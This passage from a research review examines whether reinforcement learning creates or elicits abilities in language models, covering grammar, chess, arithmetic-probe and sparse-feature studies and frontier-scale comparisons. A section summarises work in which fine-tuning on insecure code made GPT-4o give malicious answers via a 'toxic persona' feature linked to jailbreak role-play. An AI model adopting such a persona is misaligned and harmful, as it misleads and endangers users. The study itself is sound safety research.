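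In the reward stage, the model had to contract a long string to the single letter it was generated from. A correctly formatted chain that ended in that letter earned a reward of 1, even if the steps in between broke the grammar. Anything else earned 0. Answers were limited to 256 tokens. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but it is one step too long at difficulty 2, two steps too long at difficulty 3, and so on up to four steps at difficulty 5.

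The harder levels therefore require shortcuts. Suppose "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". Applying one rule at a time turns "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". A macro step goes directly from "bae" to "a", and a parallel step applies two rules to separate parts of the string at once.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After GRPO, the model reliably solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on difficulties 1 to 3. At first, successful answers consisted mostly of single-rule steps. Macro steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500.

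Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested rejection fine-tuning on the same problems. This method keeps a model's successful answers and trains on them as if they were demonstrations. The model improved faster at first, then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules of the grammar.

Their explanation is that GRPO also learns from failures. Take a group of G answers with n successes, and a type of step that appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO makes that step more or less likely according to the sign of

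k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it reinforces the shortcut along with everything else in them.

The case for creation is stronger here than in the 2025 dispute because the pretraining data contained no macro steps, the researchers could check every step against the rules, and heavy sampling of the base model gave no solutions at the hardest levels. The model must still have produced its first macro steps by chance during training, since GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. But as far as 1,024 samples can show, the base model had no practical chance of combining enough macro steps into a complete solution.

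Training gave the model a shorter method for problems whose rules it already knew, which is a narrower ability than solving harder problems in general. The hard levels are hard because of the length limit, and a model that could write longer answers could in principle solve them with the old rules.

Pretraining determined whether that happened. In further runs, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often contractions appeared in the pretraining chains and how often one followed another. Models that had seen few contractions in a row never reliably developed macro steps, not even one that had seen about as many contractions overall as a more successful model. Practice in carrying out a longer reduction mattered more than the number of examples.

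They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They represented the logical operations with arbitrary tokens so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about them. Supervised training taught it to remove one gate at a time. At the four levels where removing one gate at a time was too long, the GRPO-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the supervised model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

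The trained model also used one type of shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never shown or required it. It never managed another type, which had a different structure, in any of 11 opportunities. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of memorized steps, but it could apply this only to closely related cases. Because Qwen's pretraining data is unknown, this part of the study is less conclusive than the grammar experiment about whether training created the ability.

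### Chess moves before and after reward training

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. These games taught the models which moves people tend to play, but included no written reasoning. Supervised training then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. The continuations came from one of the pretrained models, so this stage didn't add analysis from a strong chess program.

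Finally, the models trained on puzzles for 1,000 to 5,000 steps of GRPO and received a reward only if they found every move of the solution. Pass@1 rose throughout. Pass@16 rose sharply at first in a 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat in larger ones and sometimes fell slightly.

Because a position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every move before and after reward training. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's three most probable moves. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from below 5% into the top three. It also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that was already in the top three, which helps explain why pass@16 didn't rise consistently.

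A 5% threshold is a generous definition of a discovery. A model that gives a move a 4% probability will play it at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so by the standard of pass@k the model could already make that move. But if a long puzzle needs three such moves, the model finds all of them only about once in 15,600 attempts. Making each move more likely could then let the model solve puzzles it almost never solved before. The flat pass@16 scores suggest that this didn't happen often.

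Even so, the change was more complicated than a uniform increase in confidence. Shen and colleagues tried to reproduce the trained model by raising all the old move probabilities to the same power and rescaling them, but the fit was only moderate and the best power varied a lot between positions. In their written reasoning, the trained models considered more alternatives and proposed better ones, but they looked no further ahead and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

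### How the starting point decides

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that we must describe the base model before we can say whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities. The proposed description covers whether the model ever samples a complete solution within a feasible budget, and whether it can carry out the individual steps when told which step to take.

If a model can already do the individual steps and produces some complete solutions, reward training only needs to make those solutions more frequent. If it can do the steps but doesn't combine them into complete solutions, reward training may or may not teach it to. If it can't do the steps either, it probably needs other training first.

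Qu tested this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, and an answer earned a reward only if every intermediate string was right. The table shows pass@1 in percent before and after 150 GRPO updates for each kind of supervised training that came first.

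| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Before GRPO, all three models in the second row carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two of them gained nothing from GRPO. Gemma did better, apparently because it had already solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were enough to start the learning. Its test results before GRPO had not set it apart from the other two.

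Performance on the individual steps was a less useful guide. Models that had practised only F and then seen 300 combined examples improved under GRPO, although they failed almost every test of G alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that testing the steps adds anything to a forecast based on complete solutions. They do show that a few successes on the training problems can determine the outcome.

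### When longer training creates something new

More training steps can't help if every answer fails, because GRPO then has no above-average answer to reinforce. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues on how many samples training needs. Under a weak KL penalty, the number is at least on the order of the largest ratio between an answer's probability in the ideal trained model and its probability in the base model. If the base model gives an answer once in a million tries and the ideal model gives it half the time, the ratio for that answer is 500,000. This is a worst-case bound, and training may need fewer samples when the model can learn steps from easy problems that hard ones also require.

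Even when rewards arrive, longer training usually hasn't widened the range of problems a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, that range was narrower after 450 steps than after 150. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO on olympiad problems. Compared with the starting model, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. In the chess models, each tenfold increase in compute for reward training added a roughly constant amount to pass@1, and that amount was larger for models with more pretraining data.

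Long runs can also produce late gains that are hard to classify. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. It also examines 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which suggests elicitation. But it also solved them 23.5% of the time with a single sampled answer, so these problems were never far beyond its ability. Problems that the model still failed before the last 2,000 steps would be a better test of what those steps added.

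The grammar experiment gives the clearest evidence that the length of a run can matter, because before iteration 5,000 reinforcement learning did little more than strengthen old rules. But a long run is not enough to create a new ability. Rejection fine-tuning levelled off on the same problems, and some models with less suitable pretraining never developed shortcuts reliably. A long run is also not always necessary, since Gemma went from no observed successes on Qu's test problems to almost half in 150 updates.

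Longer training seems to create new abilities, rather than only elicit existing ones, when learning to solve easier problems makes harder ones solvable. The model must already solve some of its training problems, and the steps it learns from them must be useful on harder ones. It also needs enough samples to catch rare successes and a training method that discourages steps associated with failure. Each stage of training amplifies what the model can already do by then, and after many stages it can solve problems that the base model could not. ProRL's varied problems and repeated resets may have allowed this on a few kinds of puzzle, but on most tasks the training made existing solutions more reliable.

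Sometimes reinforcement learning plateaus because of how the task presents information. Yuan and Xie trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. The model solved 2.5% of puzzles when it had to work from the history of its own moves, and 76.1% when the same reinforcement learning algorithm was used with the current state of the board as input. A plateau in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of a general limit on reinforcement learning, however long the run.

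## What post-training changes inside large open and proprietary models

To study how reinforcement learning changed a model's internals, and not just its pass@k scores, researchers need checkpoints from before and after the training, which few developers release. The Allen Institute for AI releases them for its Olmo 3 models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

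### Carrying digits in Olmo 3

Dalton gave the models sums with two-, four- and six-digit numbers, because it is easy to work out what a correct method must track. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so a 1 carries into the tens column and makes the tens digit 8. If a model uses the school method, its activations should contain that carry, and changing it from 1 to 0 should turn the 8 into a 7.

Dalton trained linear probes to read the carry into each column in the supervised and final checkpoints. At the end of the prompt, the probes' accuracy, averaged across layers, was 71% in the supervised checkpoint and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, accuracy was only 57% in the supervised checkpoint and 61% in the final one. Reinforcement learning therefore hardly changed how readable the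 carry was, but it wasn't very readable to begin with.

Even 74% may overstate how well the probes detected carries. With random digits, knowing one of the two digits in a column is enough to predict with 75% accuracy whether they add up to ten or more, since the sum nearly always reaches ten if that digit is a 9 and rarely does if it is a 1. A probe could therefore reach 74% by reading one digit of the question, even if the model had not worked out any carry. But each probe had at most 192 training problems for learning how to weigh 4,096 activations, so more training data might have made the probes more accurate.

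Dalton then tried to change the carry by shifting an activation along the probe's direction until it matched the opposite carry. This affected the answer no more than shifts of the same size in random directions. Dalton also used a more flexible method to search for the part of an activation that holds the carry and swap it between two problems with opposite carries. In 64 new pairs of problems, the swap produced the predicted answer once in the supervised checkpoint (1.6%) and eight times in the final one (12.5%), although it replaced about half of the activation. Copying complete activations for the eight tokens before the relevant column never produced the predicted answer.

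These models get most sums right, so they must handle carries somehow. They may spread the carry over several tokens or layers, or use shortcuts that never represent it separately. Dalton acknowledges that the interventions may also have been in the wrong place or poorly optimized. The failed interventions don't prove that the models ignore the carry, but the probe results are no evidence that the models use the signal the probes detect.

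The checkpoints differ more clearly in the reasoning they write. When they answered from one another's reasoning, all three did best with the final checkpoint's. In a separate test on 100 mostly two-digit sums, the supervised checkpoint got 89% right after its own reasoning and 96% after the final checkpoint's. It got 99% with no reasoning, so on sums this easy, the final checkpoint's reasoning helped mainly by introducing fewer mistakes.

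The carries that a model writes down seem to affect its answers. Dalton blocked the final checkpoint's attention to two passages, one that worked out a carry and one that applied it. The digit in that column then changed more often than after blocking two random passages, though the blocking also disrupted other digits. Reinforcement learning may therefore have improved the notes the model writes for its own later use more than the computation it does before writing. Training data also differed between the stages, and because the comparison left out the base model, it is unclear what supervised fine-tuning had already changed.

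### When a model doesn't use what a probe can read

Models can fail to use information even when probes can read it perfectly. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. At every layer, their probes could separate ordinary boards from boards that can't occur in a legal game. Yet the models responded to the impossible boards with ordinary moves.

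GRPO raised the share of best moves to between 27% and 76%, depending on the model and set-up. Untrained models reached at most 8% when forced to use the same answer format. But training hardly changed the probe scores. Before training, probes could already perfectly decode whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, but could only partly decode the strategic situation, such as the need to block a win.

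To find out where the models choose a move, Nagar and Tan copied activations at the answer position between boards with different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. The decision is therefore present at the answer position by layer 25, but earlier layers could have computed it at other positions in the text.

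These results weaken the probe evidence for wrappers. Jain and colleagues define a capability by what a linear readout can recover, so a sufficiently accurate probe satisfies their definition whether or not the model uses the information. The wrapper claim matters because it also implies that the old computation is intact and would control behaviour again if nothing blocked it. In their counting models, pruning and retraining brought the old behaviour back, so the case for persistence doesn't depend on probes alone. But finding chemical knowledge with a probe in a model that refuses to discuss explosives wouldn't show that the model could still use that knowledge.

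Nor do unchanged probe scores show that training changed little, given how much the tic-tac-toe models improved.

### Sparse features before and after reinforcement learning

A probe detects one property that a researcher chose in advance, while sparse features can reveal changes that nobody predicted. Three studies follow these features through reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains crosscoders on base models and on versions taught mathematics through either supervised or reinforcement learning. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that had learned to call software tools. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* applies one sparse autoencoder to the base model and every later checkpoint, so that each feature keeps the same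 direction throughout.

| Study | Models | Features after reinforcement learning | Main causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly shared with the base model, with few new or lost | Switching off 50 or 16 features undid 14–46% of the answers that training had corrected |
| *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* | Mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B | About ten account for most of the change, and the active set overlaps 72% with the base model's | Adding the amplified features to the base model reproduced the gain in correctly formatted answers |
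| Shportko and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | The method reserves some for each model in advance | Strengthening one feature raised correct tool choice by 65 points |

Shi and colleagues measure how far a feature belongs to the trained model by

‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖),

where d is the direction that the crosscoder assigns to the feature in each model. A value of 0.5 means that both models share it equally, and a value near 1 means that only the trained model has it. After reinforcement learning, few features came close to 0 or 1. Supervised training on the same problems produced many more at both ends. But the supervised models had copied a teacher's full reasoning, while the others received only a reward based on their final answers. The difference may therefore depend on whose text the model learned from.

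Their causal test is less convincing. They looked for features that were more active after reinforcement learning on questions that only the trained model answered correctly, and kept those that recurred across five benchmarks. Amplifying these features in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the wrong answers. However, the test used only questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, so any disturbance could only help the base model and hurt the trained one. On a four-option question, a base model that switches from its wrong answer to another at random will be right a third of the time. Disturbing the same number of random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

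Some of the improvement may also have come from answer format. The base version of Qwen3-4B scored 20% on CommonsenseQA, no better than guessing among its five options. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B started at 78% and ended at 76%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* grades each answer leniently, for correctness alone, and strictly, for correctness inside the right tags. A short training run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the features that training amplified to the untrained model's activations raised strict accuracy to 19.2%. Most of those features respond to operators, paragraph breaks and similar markers. The change was greatest near the output, as one would expect if training had added a wrapper.

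If the base model and the trained model have the same number of active features, the 72% overlap means that they share about 83% of them. But the autoencoder explains only 48% of the variance in the layer's activations, and training could have changed the rest without affecting the overlap.

Another set of features appeared to support the arithmetic itself. Removing them from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on school mathematics from 36% to 24%. Forcing them on in the base model added only 6 points, while reinforcement learning added about 34. The trained model seems to rely on these features and on something else that a fixed intervention can't supply. The paper establishes these causal effects only at 1.5 billion parameters, and its tests on models with 3 and 7 billion were inconclusive.

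Prompting the base model with a few examples gives some of the paper's best evidence for elicitation. The examples raised its score on school mathematics from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On harder problems, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Examples alone therefore gave the base model nearly all of the trained model's gain on school mathematics and about a third of it on the harder problems.

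The finding that a single feature controls tool use depends partly on how Shportko and colleagues built their crosscoder. It reserves up to 10% of its features for each model and prevents the other model from using them. The method doesn't test whether the base model has the same direction, so a feature exclusive to the trained model may not be new. An ordinary crosscoder, with no reserved features, needed two features for a gain of 57.5 points and 33 for a gain of 70. The researchers also amplified the feature in the trained model, which chose the right tool on only 19% of a larger set of prompts. The feature therefore seems to turn on an ability that the model had but rarely used.

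In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared the connections between components in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. They report that GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, made the signals along these connections stronger and more varied, while DPO had weak or inconsistent effects. Stronger signals would fit the feature studies, in which training mainly changes how active existing features are.

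The pattern is less uniform than this summary suggests. On college mathematics, GRPO weakened the average signal in DeepSeek's model at three of the four settings. Only one pair used DPO, so its different result could come from the model rather than from DPO. The PPO pair is the closest of the four to RLHF because it used a learned reward model, but that model scored steps in mathematical solutions instead of predicting human preferences.

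### Making a base model reason

If reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses abilities it already has, then the right changes to a base model's internal activations should make it reason like its trained version. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and trained models with up to 32 billion parameters.

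They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. They then let the base model write the solution while the reasoning model followed along. Wherever the two would have chosen different tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined the kind of sentence, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model's activations. They measured success by

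(combined − base) / (reasoning − base),

the share of the gap in accuracy that the combined system closes. For models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, this share averaged 76%. For models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, it averaged only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use existing reasoning mechanisms, while learning from a teacher's reasoning adds or changes the mechanisms themselves.

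The results follow a clear pattern that isn't visible in the average. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed for the models trained only with reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | School mathematics | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83 | 95 | 107 |
| 1.5 billion | 71 | 83 | 88 |
| 7 billion | 88 | 50 | 49 |
| 32 billion | 94 | 60 | 49 |

On the two harder sets, the method closed most or all of the gap in the small models but only about half of it in the large ones. Reinforcement learning had also improved the small models less, adding 9 points on MATH500 at 0.5 billion parameters compared with 35 points at 32 billion. For the larger models, this kind of elicitation explains much of the improvement in mathematics but leaves a lot unexplained on the harder problems.

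The reasoning model also contributes more than timing. It processes the whole solution as the base model writes it, and any calculation it does can influence where the two models disagree. Each signal carries little information, and the researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens, so the reasoning model could hardly have supplied the answers. Random vectors made the base model worse, which shows that the trained directions matter. But the base model on its own still can't identify when to check a result, and learning to do so could require substantial new mechanisms.

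For QwQ-32B, which was trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning, the method closed only about 20% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may miss mechanisms that the base model has. Still, the 76% figure comes from an unusually simple training process, and it would be unwise to apply it to commercial reasoning models.

### A persona feature in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used sparse features to examine the company's own GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of bad advice on a subject such as car maintenance. The model then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, the effect that Schreiber and Goldstein later measured in models of different sizes.

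"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o. It ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning, then tested the top 1,000 by adding each one to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour.

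Fine-tuning had therefore amplified a feature that already existed. The method was likely to find such a feature because the researchers trained the autoencoder on pretraining text. A direction that fine-tuning had created might not appear in the autoencoder's dictionary. Some of the increase in a feature can also come from the subject of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refines the comparison to cancel out changes that ordinary training on the same subject would also cause.

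The misbehaviour was easy to remove. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave malicious answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. The health data therefore suppressed the malicious answers more thoroughly than the insecure coding.

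This is a good example of revival in a large proprietary model, but the revived behaviour was that of an assistant that had already gone through OpenAI's post-training. The experiment shows that brief bad training after post-training is easy to undo, not that post-training itself is a thin layer on top of the pretrained model.

The persona feature was also a more sensitive measure than behaviour. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still showed no misalignment in tests.

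None of this fine-tuning was RLHF. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, but another model graded the answers, so no human preferences were involved. The misalignment spread in o3-mini too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. But the researchers compared features in GPT-4o after supervised training, so the evidence on o3-mini comes only from what it wrote.

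The OpenAI study also includes versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training. Under supervised training, GPT-4o became misaligned about as readily with safety training as without it. Under reinforcement learning, o3-mini became substantially more misaligned when it had no safety training. The study suggests that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. These results are evidence about safety training, but they don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the GPT-4o version without safety training had still been trained against a reward model.

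None of these studies compares the internals of a frontier model before and after RLHF. The GPT-4o experiment comes closest in the kind of model it examines, but the researchers note that its fine-tuning was brief. They expected the model's representations to stay much the same, so an autoencoder trained beforehand could still describe them. They suggest that longer and broader post-training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

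## How far these experiments are from a frontier training run

The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice warned that longer and broader post-training might require different tools. Developers of open models publish enough to estimate how much longer and broader a real run is. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, with data, settings and checkpoints for every stage of building its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Dalton chose the Olmo 3 family because no other open-weight reasoning model had a complete record of its post-training.

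Other open models are much closer to the frontier in size, but their developers disclose less. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one with 1.6 trillion parameters, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. The developer's page for Kimi K3, Kimi (2026), gives a size of 2.8 trillion parameters and leaves the training details to a technical report. These models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

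OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these figures for their leading models. The table compares two of the toy models with two of the open ones. Where developers don't report the number of steps, the table gives the amount of data divided by the batch size.

| | Compiled counter | Grammar counter | Olmo 3 7B Think | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Three small blocks | About 3 million | 7 billion | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion per token | Not published |
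| Pretraining data | None | Strings from one grammar | 5.93 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens | Not published |
| Pretraining steps | None | 10,000 to 200,000 | About 1.5 million | At least 350,000 | Not published |
| Tasks in fine-tuning | 1 | 1, after 5 in pretraining | About 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts in four domains | More than ten specialist models | Not itemized |
| Fine-tuning steps | 10,000 | 10,000 | About 45,000 supervised, 1,200 DPO, 1,400 reinforcement learning | Not stated | Not published |
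| Learning rate as a fraction of the pretraining peak | No pretraining | 1/10 to 1/1,000 | 1/6 supervised, 1/3,750 DPO, 1/300 reinforcement learning | Not stated | Not published |
| Training signal | Correct answers | Correct answers | Written answers, preference pairs, programs, an AI judge | Written answers, programs and AI grading for the specialists, then imitation of them | Described in general terms |

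The supervised figure for Olmo assumes that the stated 45.4 billion tokens cover both passes over the data. The fractions for the grammar counter come from the learning rates in the appendix of Jain and colleagues' paper. These don't quite match the main text, which describes the medium and small rates as a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate.

### How much of this is RLHF

Very little of the training in the two open runs is RLHF in the strict sense. In Olmo 3 Think's DPO stage, every preferred answer came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, so no person compared them. In the reinforcement learning stage, 29% of the prompts were mathematics, 29% were instructions with checkable constraints, 22% were programming and 20% were general chat. Programs scored the answers to the first three kinds of prompt, and another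 model judged the chat answers.

*DeepSeek-V4* drops the conventional reward model. For tasks that a program can't check, the model being trained grades answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading too. Human annotators supply only a small set of examples.

DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with supervised and then reinforcement learning. A single student model then learns from all of them by minimizing

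Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ),

where π is the student, πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. Here the KL term pulls the student toward other models instead of holding it near its starting point. The student writes the text itself, as in reinforcement learning, but it copies its teachers' probabilities for every possible next token.

The final DeepSeek model is hard to compare with the models in the experiments on wrappers. Venhoff and colleagues found signs that learning from a teacher's written reasoning changes a model's mechanisms more than reinforcement learning does, but they didn't test student models that write their own text. The final model could therefore be either more or less different from its base model than any of its specialists is.

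### Steps, learning rates and compute

The toy models' fine-tuning was long relative to their pretraining. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their grammar models for 10,000 steps after 10,000 to 200,000 steps of pretraining, so fine-tuning was 5% to 100% as long as pretraining. By comparison, reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 7B Think lasted 1,400 steps after about 1.5 million, or roughly 0.1% as long.

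Smaller language models fall in between. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) starts from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with 1.9 million pretraining steps and adds 13,466 supervised steps, 2,905 DPO steps and 2,604 steps in each reinforcement learning stage. Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model alongside their chess models, with up to 95,368 pretraining steps and up to 3,000 reinforcement learning steps, about 3% of the longest pretraining run.

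With the adaptive optimizers common in language-model training, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the number of steps times the learning rate gives a crude ceiling on how far a weight can move. For the grammar counter with 200,000 pretraining steps, the fine-tuning ceiling was 0.005%, 0.05% or 0.5% of the pretraining ceiling, depending on the learning rate. For Olmo 3 7B Think, the ceiling was about 0.5% of the pretraining ceiling in supervised fine-tuning and 0.0003% in reinforcement learning.

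These figures use peak learning rates and ignore warm-up and decay, so only large differences between them are meaningful. But Olmo's two stages differ by a factor of roughly a thousand. By this measure, its supervised training resembles the grammar runs at 10⁻⁴, where the old behaviour mostly disappeared and pruning seldom brought it back. The figure for its reinforcement learning is lower than even that for the grammar runs at 10⁻⁶, where the evidence for wrappers was clearest.

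Supervised training on Olmo also does not fit Jain and colleagues' definition of fine-tuning well, because its peak learning rate was only six times lower than the pretraining peak and was higher than the rate at the end of the main pretraining stage. So, at least in Olmo, the objection that real post-training is too heavy for the toy results to apply is stronger for supervised training on long written reasoning than for the reinforcement learning that followed.

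Reinforcement learning looks much larger when measured in compute. The timings that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter model imply about 43,000 GPU-days for the base model. Reinforcement learning took about 1,100 GPU-days for the first release and another 4,700 for an extended version, Olmo 3.1. Together these are about 13% of the base model's compute. During reinforcement learning, generating answers took about five times as much compute as learning from them.

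Outside estimates of how much reinforcement learning costs relative to pretraining can be far off. *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, put the cost of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of its base model's pretraining cost. DeepSeek later gave a cost of $294,000 for R1, about 5% of the $5.576 million that Ettinger and colleagues cite for the base model. The share may be much higher in closed laboratories, as xAI said in 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at pretraining scale. The compute share doesn't measure how far the weights moved, even when it is high.

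### Larger models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 500,000 times as many parameters as the grammar counter. Its size probably helps old abilities persist, but by less than the parameter count suggests. Researchers usually expect new learning to interfere less with old abilities in a larger network because it has more room, which fits Harmon and colleagues' finding that larger models forgot somewhat less in instruction tuning. But room also depends on how much a network has to store. The grammar counter had 3 million parameters for five tasks about three letters, while a frontier model stores much of what people have written, so the frontier model may well be the more crowded of the two.

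Fine-tuning is less likely to change only a few components in larger models, because they tend to spread a task over more components. The change can still be simple even if it isn't local.

Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, has 384 experts, which are separate small MLPs. A router picks six of them for each token, and one more expert is always active. Fine-tuning could suppress an ability by changing the router and leaving the experts that support the ability alone, which can't happen in the toy models because they have no experts. An expert that receives no tokens during fine-tuning gets no gradient from them, which should protect whatever it stores. The router change would be a literal wrapper around the ability, and easy to undo. The internal studies of open models described so far didn't look for such a change because they used models without experts.

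Revival should be faster in a larger model, but so should all learning. Size probably improves generality, meaning how well the new behaviour holds up outside the training examples, because a larger model has more existing abilities and is more likely to have one that solves the whole task. But it also has more weakly relevant abilities that a narrow dataset could reward.

### Broader pretraining

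Jain and colleagues had to choose which abilities their models brought to fine-tuning. Broad pretraining makes a model more likely to have a relevant ability, and developers now deliberately add data to increase those odds. Near the end of base-model training, Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written reasoning in a mixture of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* adds data from agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, before post-training. These additions are similar to what Jain and colleagues did when they raised the share of b-counting in pretraining from 0.001 to 0.1 or 0.3.

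The results for those higher shares should therefore be more relevant, which means that broad pretraining favours persistence, fast revival and generality. It makes wrappers in the strict sense rarer, because fewer of the abilities that fine-tuning draws on will be only weakly relevant. When a model can already do most of the new task, training mainly amplifies an existing ability, and that change may not be confined to a few removable components.

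The selection of problems in reinforcement learning strengthens this tendency. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues dropped prompts that the starting model solved more than 62.5% of the time. During training, they skipped any group of eight answers that all had the same score, since such a group gives no gradient. On problems marked only right or wrong, the model therefore learned from those it solved in some attempts but not others. One would expect training on these problems to elicit abilities the model already had, at least at first.

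Safety training is a partial exception, because it has to stop a model from using what it knows. Broad pretraining gives the model more dangerous knowledge to suppress and gives users more ways to elicit it, including languages and phrasings that are absent from the safety data. For safety training, the toy experiments in which fine-tuning changed the response to one prompt token but not to others may be a better guide than the counting results.

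### Broader fine-tuning data

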